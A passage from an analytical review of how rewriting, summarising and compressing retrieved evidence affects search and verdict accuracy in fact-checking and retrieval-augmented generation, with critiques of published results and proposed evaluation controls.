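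Their main measure was mean reciprocal rank at 10 (MRR@10). Each query scores 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result, or zero if the first ten results contain none, and MRR@10 is the average of these scores. If the first relevant result is first for one claim and fourth for another, and a third claim has none in the top ten, MRR@10 is (1 + 1/4 + 0)/3, or about 0.42.

Copied sentences scored almost the same, at 0.43. Standalone rewrites scored between 0.46 and 0.59, depending on the model that wrote them, and free extraction scored between 0.78 and 0.88. MRR@10 depends only on the first relevant result, so the researchers also measured recall, the share of an article's evidence that appears in the top ten. Recall was 0.21 for copied sentences, 0.23 to 0.36 for rewrites and 0.48 to 0.57 for free extraction.

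The table ranks the models by their search scores for rewrites. It also gives their scores for predicting verdicts, which the next part explains.

| Model | Search: rewrites (B) | Search: free extraction (C) | Verdicts: copies (A) | Verdicts: rewrites (B) | Verdicts: free extraction (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
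| Llama-4-Scout | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.81 |

In the body of the paper, the best rewrites scored 37% higher than copied sentences (0.59 compared with 0.43). The abstract, including the version Sahitaj and colleagues published at a conference in May 2026, gives the gain as "up to" 30%, and the description of the public data set, *PrimeFacts*, gives it as about 30%. Neither explains the difference. The average gain over the six models was 20%, so 30% isn't a typical result either.

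Several features of the test favour rewriting. The search program, BM25, matches words and gives more weight to rare ones, such as names. It does not match "jobless" with "out of work", so spelling out a name in a rewrite helps more than it might in a search by meaning. Each query is also the exact claim that the article was written to check. A future user would phrase the claim differently and might find evidence from another article more useful, but this test would count that evidence as a wrong result.

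The scores for free extraction need particular caution because the model that extracts the statements has read the claim that later serves as the query, and it also chooses which points to include. Only about 25% of the sources behind the statements overlap with the linked evidence, so mode C differs from mode A in content as well as wording. Its high scores show that statements written with a claim in view are easy to find with that claim, but it is impossible to tell how much of the gain comes from rewriting.

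### Whether the evidence leads to the right verdict

In the second test, a reader model received a claim with the evidence from its article and predicted PolitiFact's verdict. The two-class version groups "true" with "mostly true" claims and "false" with "mostly false" claims, and leaves out "half true" claims.

The score is Macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes, so a model cannot do well by favouring the more common class. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's predictions of a class that are right) and recall (the share of that class that the model finds). About 64% of the claims are in the false class, so a program that always answered "false" would be right about 64% of the time. Its Macro-F1 would be only 0.39, the average of 0.78 for the false class and 0 for the true class.

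With copied sentences, the six models scored between 0.57 and 0.68, so the sentences that journalists link to a source are already quite informative. Standalone rewrites added 4 to 7 points. The gains were less consistent in the harder, five-verdict version of the test, where copied sentences scored 0.21 to 0.28 and rewrites 0.22 to 0.35. Llama-3.3-70B gained 7 points, two models gained one point, and Llama-4-Scout gained nothing.

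The abstract's larger claim, a gain of 10 to 20 points, fits only free extraction, which scored 11 to 19 points above copied sentences in the two-class test. A designer who plans to rewrite chosen sentences should expect a gain closer to 4 to 7 points.

Sahitaj and colleagues' scores also contradict their statement that models improved less from mode B to mode C than from A to B, which they interpret as diminishing returns. In the two-class test, every model gained more from B to C (6 to 12 points) than from A to B. In the five-class test, five of the six models did, and the sixth gained the same at each step. So choosing different content, or writing it with the claim and the whole article in view, seems to matter at least as much as making a given sentence stand alone.

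Some of this gain could come from the journalist's reasoning. The researchers found no leaked verdicts in the 200 statements they checked by hand. But the journalist argues towards the verdict throughout a fact-checking article, so a model that summarizes the key points may pass on the conclusion without using the word "false". That would help someone who wants to reuse PolitiFact's judgement, but it would make the gain a weaker test of whether rewritten evidence helps a model to reason on its own.

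The reader models also had to say which evidence they used. In the two-class test, they cited 71% to 93% of the copied sentences and 64% to 78% of the rewrites. The researchers suggest that each rewrite may be more informative, so a model needs fewer of them, but add that the figure may simply reflect how models select evidence.

### Whether more faithful rewrites are more useful

Sahitaj and colleagues observe that the two models with the highest DFS in mode B also did well in search and verdicts, "aligning faithfulness with utility". DFS rewards a rewrite for preserving the source sentence and for using new words.

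The evidence for this appears strong. The table above lists the six models from worst to best at search, which is also their order by DFS. If the two rankings were unrelated, the chance of a perfect match would be 1 in 720.

The next table extends the comparison with rank correlations calculated from the published scores. A value of 1 means two rankings are identical, and −1 means one reverses the other. "New wording" is one minus the overlap implied by each model's entailment score and DFS.

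| Score in mode B | Search with rewrites | Verdicts with rewrites | Verdicts with copies | Gain in verdicts from copies to rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFS | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Preservation (entailment) | −0.71 | −0.94 | −0.94 | −0.26 |
| New wording | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

New wording tracks search success exactly as well as DFS does, although Qwen3-32B and Llama-4-Scout are so close on new wording that rounding could reverse their order. Preservation, the half of DFS related to faithfulness, correlates negatively with search success (−0.71). With six models, a correlation at least that far from zero would arise by chance about one time in seven, so this doesn't show that preservation makes evidence harder to find. More likely, near copies preserve the source best and are hard to find for the same reason that copies are. But the results suggest that DFS tracks search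 success because it measures how much the model changed the text.

The correlation between DFS and verdict scores has a different weakness. It is just as strong for copied sentences, where the quality of a model's rewrites cannot have affected the scores. Each model judged claims as well as rewriting evidence, and a model that is good at one task is often good at the other. Using each model's gain from copies to rewrites removes some of this effect. DFS still correlates with the gain, but the gains differ by only three points between models and are calculated from rounded scores.

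Added names alone could explain the link between DFS and search, even if faithfulness has no effect. The table below uses the earlier example, with the claim "The governor's tax cuts doubled unemployment" and the source sentence "The rate doubled in 2016." It shows how many of the claim's five main words (governor's, tax, cuts, doubled, unemployment) a keyword search would find in each version. DFS is calculated with an assumed entailment score of 0.95 for every rewrite.

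| Evidence | Claim words found | DFS | Supported by the article? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The rate doubled in 2016." | 1 of 5 | 0 | Yes |
| "The unemployment rate doubled in 2016, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics." | 2 of 5 | 0.58 | Yes |
| "The governor's tax cuts doubled the unemployment rate in 2016." | 5 of 5 | 0.48 | No |

Both rewrites score higher than the copy on DFS and in search, and the invention is the easiest to find by search. A mode B model, which is given the claim, could produce such a sentence. It is unlikely to do so often, because evidence that repeats a false claim as fact would push the reader model towards the wrong verdict, and verdicts improved. Less harmful borrowing, such as using the claim's version of a politician's name, could raise search scores without affecting verdicts much.

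The mode C results are another reason not to equate the two qualities. From mode B to mode C, the entailment score fell for all six models and DFS fell for four, yet search and two-class verdicts improved for all six. For Llama-3.3-70B, DFS fell from 0.21 to 0.09, while the search score rose from 0.59 to 0.84 and the verdict score from 0.74 to 0.81. If DFS measured what makes evidence useful, it should have moved with the search and verdict scores. Free extraction may still be faithful to the article, since a statement that draws on several sentences need not entail the single one it cites.

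The study shows that standalone rewrites help with search and verdicts on average, and that models that change more of the text tend to produce rewrites that are easier to find. It did not measure support, so it provides no direct evidence on whether supported rewrites are more useful than unsupported ones.

### An experiment to separate the causes

A better test would compare different versions of the same sentence, so that the choice of content stays fixed. For each linked sentence, a researcher could prepare six versions:

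1. An exact copy.
2. The copy with a label giving the article's subject and date, and the speaker if there is one.
3. A rewording that adds no context.
4. A standalone rewrite by a model that has seen the article but not the claim.
5. A standalone rewrite by the same model after it has seen the claim.
6. The fourth version with one supported detail replaced by a plausible detail of the same kind that the article does not support.

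Each comparison would then address one explanation:

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 2 with 1 | The value of added context without any rewriting |
| 3 with 1 | The value of new wording alone |
| 4 with 2 | The value of working the context into the sentence |
| 5 with 4 | The effect of showing the rewriter the claim |
| 6 with 4 | The effect of losing support when length and new wording stay the same |

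The last comparison matters most for faithfulness. The two versions would have almost the same DFS, so any difference in usefulness would come from support. The replaced details should include some that matter to the verdict and some that don't, because an invented year could change the answer while an invented middle name may do no harm.

Ross and colleagues found that rewording whole pages rarely improved accuracy, which suggests that the third version would gain little over the copy. If the labelled copy did nearly as well as the standalone rewrite, designers could get most of the benefit without letting a model change the sentence.

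Every reader model should receive the rewrites from every rewriting model, which gives 36 combinations with six of each. This separates good rewriting from good judging. If a rewriter's evidence improves verdicts whichever model reads it, the improvement comes from the evidence. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) similarly separates errors in automatic citation checking caused by the evidence from errors caused by the claim's wording. It found that the evidence was the main bottleneck, though only for papers in library and information science.

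The queries should include versions of each claim written by people who have not seen the evidence, and the test should use semantic search as well as BM25. If rewrites then lost most of their advantage, shared words were probably the source of that advantage. Using articles published after the models' training ended would also help, because neither the rewriter nor the reader could rely on memory.

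A thousand PolitiFact articles would provide about 3,800 linked sentences. Six rewriting models would produce nearly 23,000 rewrites of the fourth kind alone. Researchers could then test whether a supported rewrite is more useful than an unsupported rewrite of the same sentence, instead of comparing six averages. Rewrites from one article are not independent, so margins of error should be calculated with the article as the unit.

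People could read a smaller sample, with some of the altered versions mixed in, and decide whether the evidence supports the claim. They should be able to check the source. The researcher should record how long they take, how often they decide correctly, and how often they notice the altered detail.

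## Training rewriters for useful answers

Developers can train an extraction model to write useful evidence. They usually reward it when a reader model, given that evidence, answers a question correctly. Nobody has to label the evidence, because question sets come with reference answers. But the reader can also answer correctly from its own memory, or from a detail that the extraction model invented, and the extraction model then gets the same reward as it would for good evidence.

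### Keeping the summaries that help the reader

Xu, Shi and Choi (2023), in *RECOMP*, trained two small compressors, which shorten retrieved documents before a reader model sees them. One selects sentences and the other writes a summary. To train the second, they took four steps:

1. GPT-3.5 summarised the five best documents for each training question.
2. The reader model, Flan-UL2, answered the question with and without the summary.
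3. The researchers removed summaries that did not improve the answer.
4. A much smaller model learned to write summaries like those that remained, or to return nothing when the documents did not help.

None of these steps checks whether the source documents support the summary. Afterwards, Xu and colleagues judged 30 summaries by each writer on each of three sets of questions. The sets were TriviaQA; Natural Questions (NQ), which consists of real Google searches; and HotpotQA, where most answers combine facts from several documents.

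| Questions | Writer | Fully faithful | Sufficient to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | GPT-3.5 | 90% | 97% |
| NQ | Trained compressor | 80% | 100% |
| TriviaQA | GPT-3.5 | 97% | 90% |
| TriviaQA | Trained compressor | 83% | 96% |
| HotpotQA | GPT-3.5 | 74% | 78% |
| HotpotQA | Trained compressor | 67% | 74% |

The trained compressor's summaries were faithful less often than its teacher's on all three sets, but sufficient more often on two. The gaps in faithfulness were only three, four and two summaries. Across the three sets, 69 of the compressor's 90 summaries were faithful, against 78 of 90 for the teacher, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twelve. The compressor was also far smaller than its teacher, GPT-3.5, which could explain the lower faithfulness even if the filter had no effect. The judges counted information towards sufficiency whether or not it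 came from the documents, so a correct invention could make a summary sufficient.

An upper limit that Xu and colleagues calculated for sentence selection is a stronger sign of trouble. For each NQ question, they tried every retrieved sentence and kept the one that led to the best answer. With these sentences, the reader answered 60.2% of the questions correctly, but only 34% of the sentences contained the answer. So for at least 26% of the questions, the reader answered correctly from a sentence that didn't contain the answer. It could answer 22% with no evidence, and some sentences may have cued a memorized answer or led to a lucky guess. Xu and colleagues trained their sentence-selecting compressor on labels chosen in much the same way.

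GPT-3.5 summaries that lacked the right answer also misled the reader, which still took its answer from the summary 85% of the time. Xu and colleagues suggest that a summary written for a question tends to contain something that looks like an answer. The rate for the trained compressor's summaries was 39%, but the two rates cover different questions, and a reader cannot copy from an empty summary.

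### Scoring support as well as usefulness

In *SEER*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) also trained their extraction model to write evidence that the source supports. The model, based on Llama 2, writes ten candidate pieces of evidence for each question. Software removes near duplicates, and other models score the rest. The extraction model is then trained to favor the candidates with higher scores.

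For a question *q*, its correct answer *a*, the retrieved passages *P* and a piece of evidence *e*, the three scores are:

- faithfulness = AlignScore(*P*, *e*), an entailment model's estimate of support
- helpfulness = sigmoid(log[*p*(*a* | *q*, *e*) / *p*(*a* | *q*)]), where *p* is the probability that a reader model gives to the correct answer
- conciseness = the similarity in meaning between *e* and a full-sentence version of the answer

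The helpfulness formula simplifies to *p*(*a* | *q*, *e*) / [*p*(*a* | *q*, *e*) + *p*(*a* | *q*)]. If the evidence raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.6, the score is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Evidence that makes no difference scores 0.5, even if the reader was already certain of the answer. The formula is better than rewarding every correct answer because it accounts for what the reader could do without the evidence. But an answer that the extraction model adds from memory raises the probability just as well as one from the passages.

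SEER combines the scores in a weighted sum, giving more weight to those that vary more. It divides each score's standard deviation by its mean to get *c*, and sets the weight in proportion to exp(*c*/*τ*), where *τ* controls how far the weights can differ. Suppose that *τ* is 1 and *c* is 0.1 for faithfulness, 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.3 for conciseness. The weights are then 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, which changes the winner in this invented example:

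| Candidate | Faithfulness | Helpfulness | Conciseness | Equal weights | SEER's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well supported | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.60 | **0.70** | 0.68 |
| Poorly supported | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.68 | **0.71** |

If most candidates are faithful, the faithfulness score varies little and has less influence on which candidate is chosen, so a rare candidate with invented content can be chosen more easily.

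The study's own comparison supports this, though the effect is small. With equal weights, faithfulness rose from 0.901 to 0.904 on NQ and from 0.894 to 0.903 on HotpotQA. Helpfulness fell from 0.703 to 0.696 on NQ and from 0.674 to 0.668 on HotpotQA.

Training improved faithfulness by 10.2%, helpfulness by 6.16% and conciseness by 1.70%, averaged over three sets of questions. However, the same scorers guided the training and measured these gains, so some of the improvement in faithfulness could come from wording that AlignScore scores highly, such as copied text. A different checker or human judges would give better evidence.

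A summed reward also lets high helpfulness make up for low support. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), which trains a medical search agent, avoids this by giving the reward for a correct answer only if the answer also meets a faithfulness condition. However, to choose its initial training examples, it uses the mean entailment score across claims, which can be high even when one claim is invented.

Rewarding support alone fails too, as Pham and colleagues found when their model learned to copy, or to refuse questions once copying carried a penalty. Their solution, Authored-Sentence Credit, scores each sentence separately. A sentence earns nothing if the model copied it, if the question alone supports it, or if the passages do not. For the rest, if *p* is the checker's probability of support and *κ* is the threshold for acceptance, the credit is:

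1 − ln *p* / ln *κ*

With a threshold of 0.5, a sentence with a probability of 0.6 scores 0.26 and one with 0.9 scores 0.85. Training then compares individual sentences rather than whole answers, so a copied sentence doesn't benefit from good sentences around it. Across four models and five sets of questions, the method cut the error rate of the models' own sentences by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported ones by 46%.

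The method suits long answers better than rewritten evidence. If a long sentence needs only a small addition, the method, like DFS, would count a good rewrite as copied and give it no credit.

### Rewarding the answer without checking support

EviOmni, a later system by some of SEER's creators, has no reward for support. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, train one model to reason about the passages, extract evidence and answer the question. Its reward is:

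*R* = *λ*₁*R*<sub>answer</sub> + *λ*₂*R*<sub>length</sub> + *λ*₃*R*<sub>format</sub>

*R*<sub>answer</sub> measures the word overlap between the answer and the reference answer. *R*<sub>length</sub> is higher when the evidence is much shorter than the passages and the reasoning is fairly full. *R*<sub>format</sub> is 1 if the output has the required layout and 0 otherwise. The *λ* values are fixed weights.

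If the model could see the passages while answering, a correct answer would say little about the evidence. The model therefore answers each question three times from different inputs:

| Answer | What the model can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| First | Question, passages and reasoning | Evidence |
| Second | Question and evidence | Passages and reasoning |
| Third | Everything | Nothing |

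The researchers call this step knowledge token masking. They remove the hidden text from the input and have the model process the rest from scratch. If they only stopped the model from attending to the hidden text, its internal states could still carry information from that text. *R*<sub>answer</sub> is the average score of the three answers.

Masking hides the passages but not what the model had already learned. Two weaknesses follow from this, though they are inferred from the reward and not from experimental results.

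The reader may not need the evidence. The 7-billion-parameter reader answered 25.0% of NQ questions correctly without any. On such questions, good and bad evidence can earn the same answer reward. Training compares several responses to the same question, so their ranking then depends on the length reward, which favours shorter evidence whether or not the missing words mattered.

The other is that the extraction model can put a remembered answer into the evidence. Suppose that, for the earlier question about who plays Jack's mother in *30 Rock*, the passages say only that "she had a recurring role as Colleen Donaghy". The reader may be unable to answer from that alone, but if the extraction model adds the name Elaine Stritch, the reader answers correctly and the extraction model gets the full reward, even though the passages don't support the name.

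The reward discourages inventions that cause wrong answers. *Highlight-Then-Summarize* (2026), which describes another method for condensing long documents, includes a case in which an unsupported claim in the summary led the model to choose the wrong option. That response would receive a lower score under EviOmni's reward. But the reward doesn't penalize an invention that is true or irrelevant to the question, unless it makes the evidence too long.

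In a preliminary experiment for EviOmni, the researchers compared a model that reasoned before extracting evidence with one that extracted it directly, using only questions whose passages contained the answer. The extracted evidence contained the answer for 75.2% of NQ questions with reasoning and 70.8% without it. Reasoning therefore seems to help a model find the right part of the source, so EviOmni's gains need not come from the model's memory. A developer could keep the reasoning step and add a check that the source supports the evidence.

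### Adding the model's own knowledge on purpose

FaviComp deliberately includes the reader model's own knowledge in the compressed evidence. Jung, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Familiarity-Aware Evidence Compression for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argue that reader models use evidence better when its wording is familiar to them, and that retrieved documents often lack information the reader model could supply.

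The method involves no training. One model summarises the documents, while the reader model writes helpful background from the question alone. They produce a single text together, and at each step the software picks the token *v* with the highest value of:

*α* log *P*<sub>reader</sub>(*v*) + (1 − *α*) log *P*<sub>summary</sub>(*v*)

If *α* is 0, the output is an ordinary summary, and if it is 1, the output comes entirely from the reader's memory. The default is 0.5, which ranks tokens by the product of the two models' probabilities. For example, if the summarising model gives "Philanthropy" a probability of 0.5 and "Skeptic" 0.2, while the reader gives them 0.05 and 0.6, "Skeptic" ranks higher, with a product of 0.12 against 0.025.

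These numbers are made up, but the words come from a real case. The question was whether the magazine *The Chronicle of Philanthropy* or *Skeptic* was published first, and the documents did not mention *Skeptic*. The ordinary summary compared the *Chronicle* with a different magazine, *Philanthropy*, and led to the wrong answer. FaviComp wrote that *Skeptic* was first published in 1992, and the reader answered correctly. That date is true, but it counts as an invention because it was not in the documents.

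The table gives the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reader on three sets of questions that require several documents. "Ideal selection" means the directly relevant evidence among the retrieved documents.

| Input | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 19.1% | 20.5% | 5.4% |
| Full documents | 30.3% | 22.0% | 8.2% |
| Summary only (*α* = 0) | 30.1% | 25.7% | 7.7% |
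| Memory only (*α* = 1) | 22.7% | 24.8% | 7.6% |
| FaviComp (*α* = 0.5) | 33.0% | 29.6% | 10.8% |
| Ideal selection | 42.3% | 35.7% | 10.2% |

This is a good argument for combining the model's memory with retrieved documents when only the answer matters. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, background written from memory helped more than the full documents did. Jung and colleagues also found that FaviComp beat the other methods when the retrieved documents lacked the answer and roughly matched them when the answer was present.

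The same result shows why FaviComp's output is unsuitable as evidence. Its advantage is on questions whose answers are not in the documents, so citing those documents would usually mislead. It also mixes its sources token by token, which makes them hard to separate later. A system could get some of the same benefit by giving the reader one text from the documents and another labelled as the model's own background, and citing only the first.

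### Copied sentences against summaries

Systems that copy sentences avoid this problem, and they may also lead to better answers on questions that combine several facts. In *S2G-RAG*, Li, Zou and colleagues (2026) describe a system that searches in several rounds. After each round, an extraction model outputs only the numbers of the sentences to keep, and software copies those sentences. They compared this method with three other ways of shortening the documents for HotpotQA, using the same search program and reader. Exact match is the share of answers identical to a reference answer.

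| Method | Form of the evidence | Exact match | Length compared with the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence numbers | Copied | 43.3% | 35% |
| RECOMP, sentence selection | Copied | 41.4% | 49% |
| Summary by a language model | Rewritten | 36.9% | 38% |
| RECOMP, summary | Rewritten | 34.9% | 19% |

The two versions of RECOMP differ by 6.5 points, but the copied evidence was about two and a half times as long, so the gap may have little to do with rewriting. Comparing the sentences copied by number with the ordinary summary is fairer because their lengths were similar. The copied sentences did 6.4 points better, but content still differed, since a summary can drop a fact that matters only in a later round.

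Xu and colleagues' original results fit this pattern. Their sentence selector and summarizer scored within half a point of each other on NQ and TriviaQA, but on HotpotQA the selector scored 30.4% and the summarizer 28.2%. These experiments are all evidence against summaries of several documents. They are not evidence against standalone rewrites, because none of them tested a rewrite that keeps one source sentence and adds its context, as PrimeFacts does.

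### How compression changes comparisons of readers

Usefulness also depends on which model reads the evidence. In *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) gave 20 reader models the same 500 HotpotQA questions, first with the original paragraphs and then with one stored set of sentences selected by RECOMP. The gap between the best and worst readers was 31.8 points with the original paragraphs and 7.8 with the compressed text. The weakest reader gained 23.8 points from compression, while the strongest lost 0.2.

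They call the share of the gap that survives "upgrade retention". Here it is 7.8/31.8, or 24.5%, with a 95% interval from −0.7% to 37.9%. EXIT, another method of selecting sentences, retained 83.6% of the gap on the same questions. A rise in average accuracy did not predict retention. EXIT raised average accuracy by 1.7 points, while one set of summaries raised it by 13.6 points but kept only 18.1% of the gap.

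Answers also changed in both directions, which the averages don't show. Across all readers and questions, RECOMP turned a wrong answer into a right one in 19.1% of cases, but it also made wrong 35.7% of the answers that had been right with the original paragraphs.

Results in *Highlight-Then-Summarize* suggest that weak readers gain more partly because the summary's writer can do the reasoning for them. With full documents, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 89.0% and Qwen3.5-Flash 72.6%. With summaries written by Claude, they scored 97.4% and 93.0%, so the gap shrank from 16.4 points to 4.4. In one example from the paper, the reader must identify which of four regions is not listed in the source, and the summary names that region, so almost any reader can repeat the answer.

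### Tracing an answer to its source

Four controls help to separate the contributions of the source, the extraction model and the reader.

The *no evidence* baseline is the reader's accuracy when it answers each question from memory. The table reports how much of the full passages' benefit over this baseline remains after extraction. Readers and scoring rules differ between systems, so the accuracy figures are comparable only within a row.

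| System | Questions | No evidence | Extracted evidence | Full passages | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECOMP (summary) | NQ | 22.0% | 37.0% | 39.4% | 86% |
| RECOMP (summary) | TriviaQA | 49.3% | 58.7% | 62.4% | 72% |
| SEER (Llama 2 reader) | NQ | 27.0% | 45.5% | 43.8% | 110% |
| SEER (Llama 2 reader) | TriviaQA | 49.0% | 67.1% | 65.7% | 108% |
| EviOmni (7B) | NQ | 25.0% | 47.0% | 48.8% | 92% |
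| EviOmni (7B) | TriviaQA | 47.3% | 64.8% | 65.3% | 97% |

On TriviaQA, RECOMP's summaries kept 94% of the reader's score with full passages, but only 72% of the gain that those passages gave over no evidence. The first figure is higher because it includes questions that the reader could answer without evidence. An evaluator can exclude these by reporting results only for questions that the reader gets wrong without evidence. This does not completely rule out memory, since a few words of evidence may help the reader recall something that the question alone did not.

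*Altered facts.* A researcher can change a fact in the source and run the whole system again. Suppose that an article says Volodymyr Zelenskyy took office in 2019, and the researcher changes the year to 2017 throughout. The outcome shows where the answer came from:

| Year in the evidence | Year in the answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2017 | Both models followed the source |
| 2017 | 2019 | The reader used its memory |
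| 2019 | 2019 | The extraction model replaced the source's fact |
| None | 2019 | The extraction model lost the fact and the reader filled it in |

Without the change, all four cases would produce the right answer.

Both models can fail this test. In *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave readers short statements that contradicted their memory. GPT-4 still answered almost half of the NQ questions from memory. To measure the strength of a memory, the researchers asked each question in seven wordings and grouped the answers that agreed. Strength is Σ(*n*<sub>k</sub>/7) ln(*n*<sub>k</sub>/7), where *n*<sub>k</sub> is the number of answers in group *k*. It is 0 if all seven answers agree, −0.41 if one differs, and −1.95 if they are all different. Readers relied on memory more often when it was stronger, so results from well-known facts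 may not apply to obscure ones.

The study also found that several paraphrases of a statement persuaded readers more than repeating it or adding detail. This supports rewriting, but it is also a warning, because the statements were false. A store with five rewrites of one sentence could make a weak source look convincing.

*When Less is More* (2026) tested 27 set-ups in which one model compressed a text and another reconstructed it. Larger compressors more often replaced facts in the source with what they had learned, for example by changing "the white strawberry" to "the red strawberry". Medium-sized models often preserved the text better. A developer who switches to a larger rewriting model should therefore repeat the altered-fact test rather than assume that fidelity has improved.

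Training can also improve models' answers while making the models respond less to the source. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) reports this for on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's feedback on the model's own outputs. The study measured accuracy on the original document separately from how models responded when the evidence that determined the answer changed.

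Tests can also exclude memory by using invented people and places, as *KEEP-Bench* does in two of its three settings. It also checks directly whether the compressed text still contains every fact needed for the answer. In the setting where one fact holds only under a stated condition, RECOMP's summaries kept everything needed in 1.4% of cases and its selected sentences in 2.5%. The best model, Gemma-4-31B, reached 71.2%. These cases are deliberately hard, and RECOMP's summaries were very short, but such losses would be easy to miss on familiar questions that a reader can answer from memory.

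An altered-fact test covers only the facts that someone changes, so it complements a general test of support, such as the one *EffComp* (2026) applies to compressed text.

Extraction models are comparable only if the same readers use their output, as in the experiment proposed earlier. The reader should not be the extraction model, because they would share the same memory. To compare readers, the evaluator should store the evidence once and give every reader that exact text, since a model may write a different summary each time. Panthi and Abdelfattah recommend also reporting results with the original passages.

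Longer evidence has more room for the answer, but also for distractions, so an evaluator can set the same word limit for each method or compare only outputs of similar length. To test whether a particular fact matters, the evaluator should compare deleting it with deleting something else of the same length, as *SELD* (2026) does for key evidence.

The pairs also help to detect lost evidence when the answer doesn't change. SELD compares the probabilities that a reader model gives to possible outputs before and after compression. When the answer stayed the same, it identified the edit that removed evidence 83% of the time, compared with 70% for other checks. It needs the original text and the reader's probabilities, so a developer can use it with open models but not with a commercial service that returns only text.
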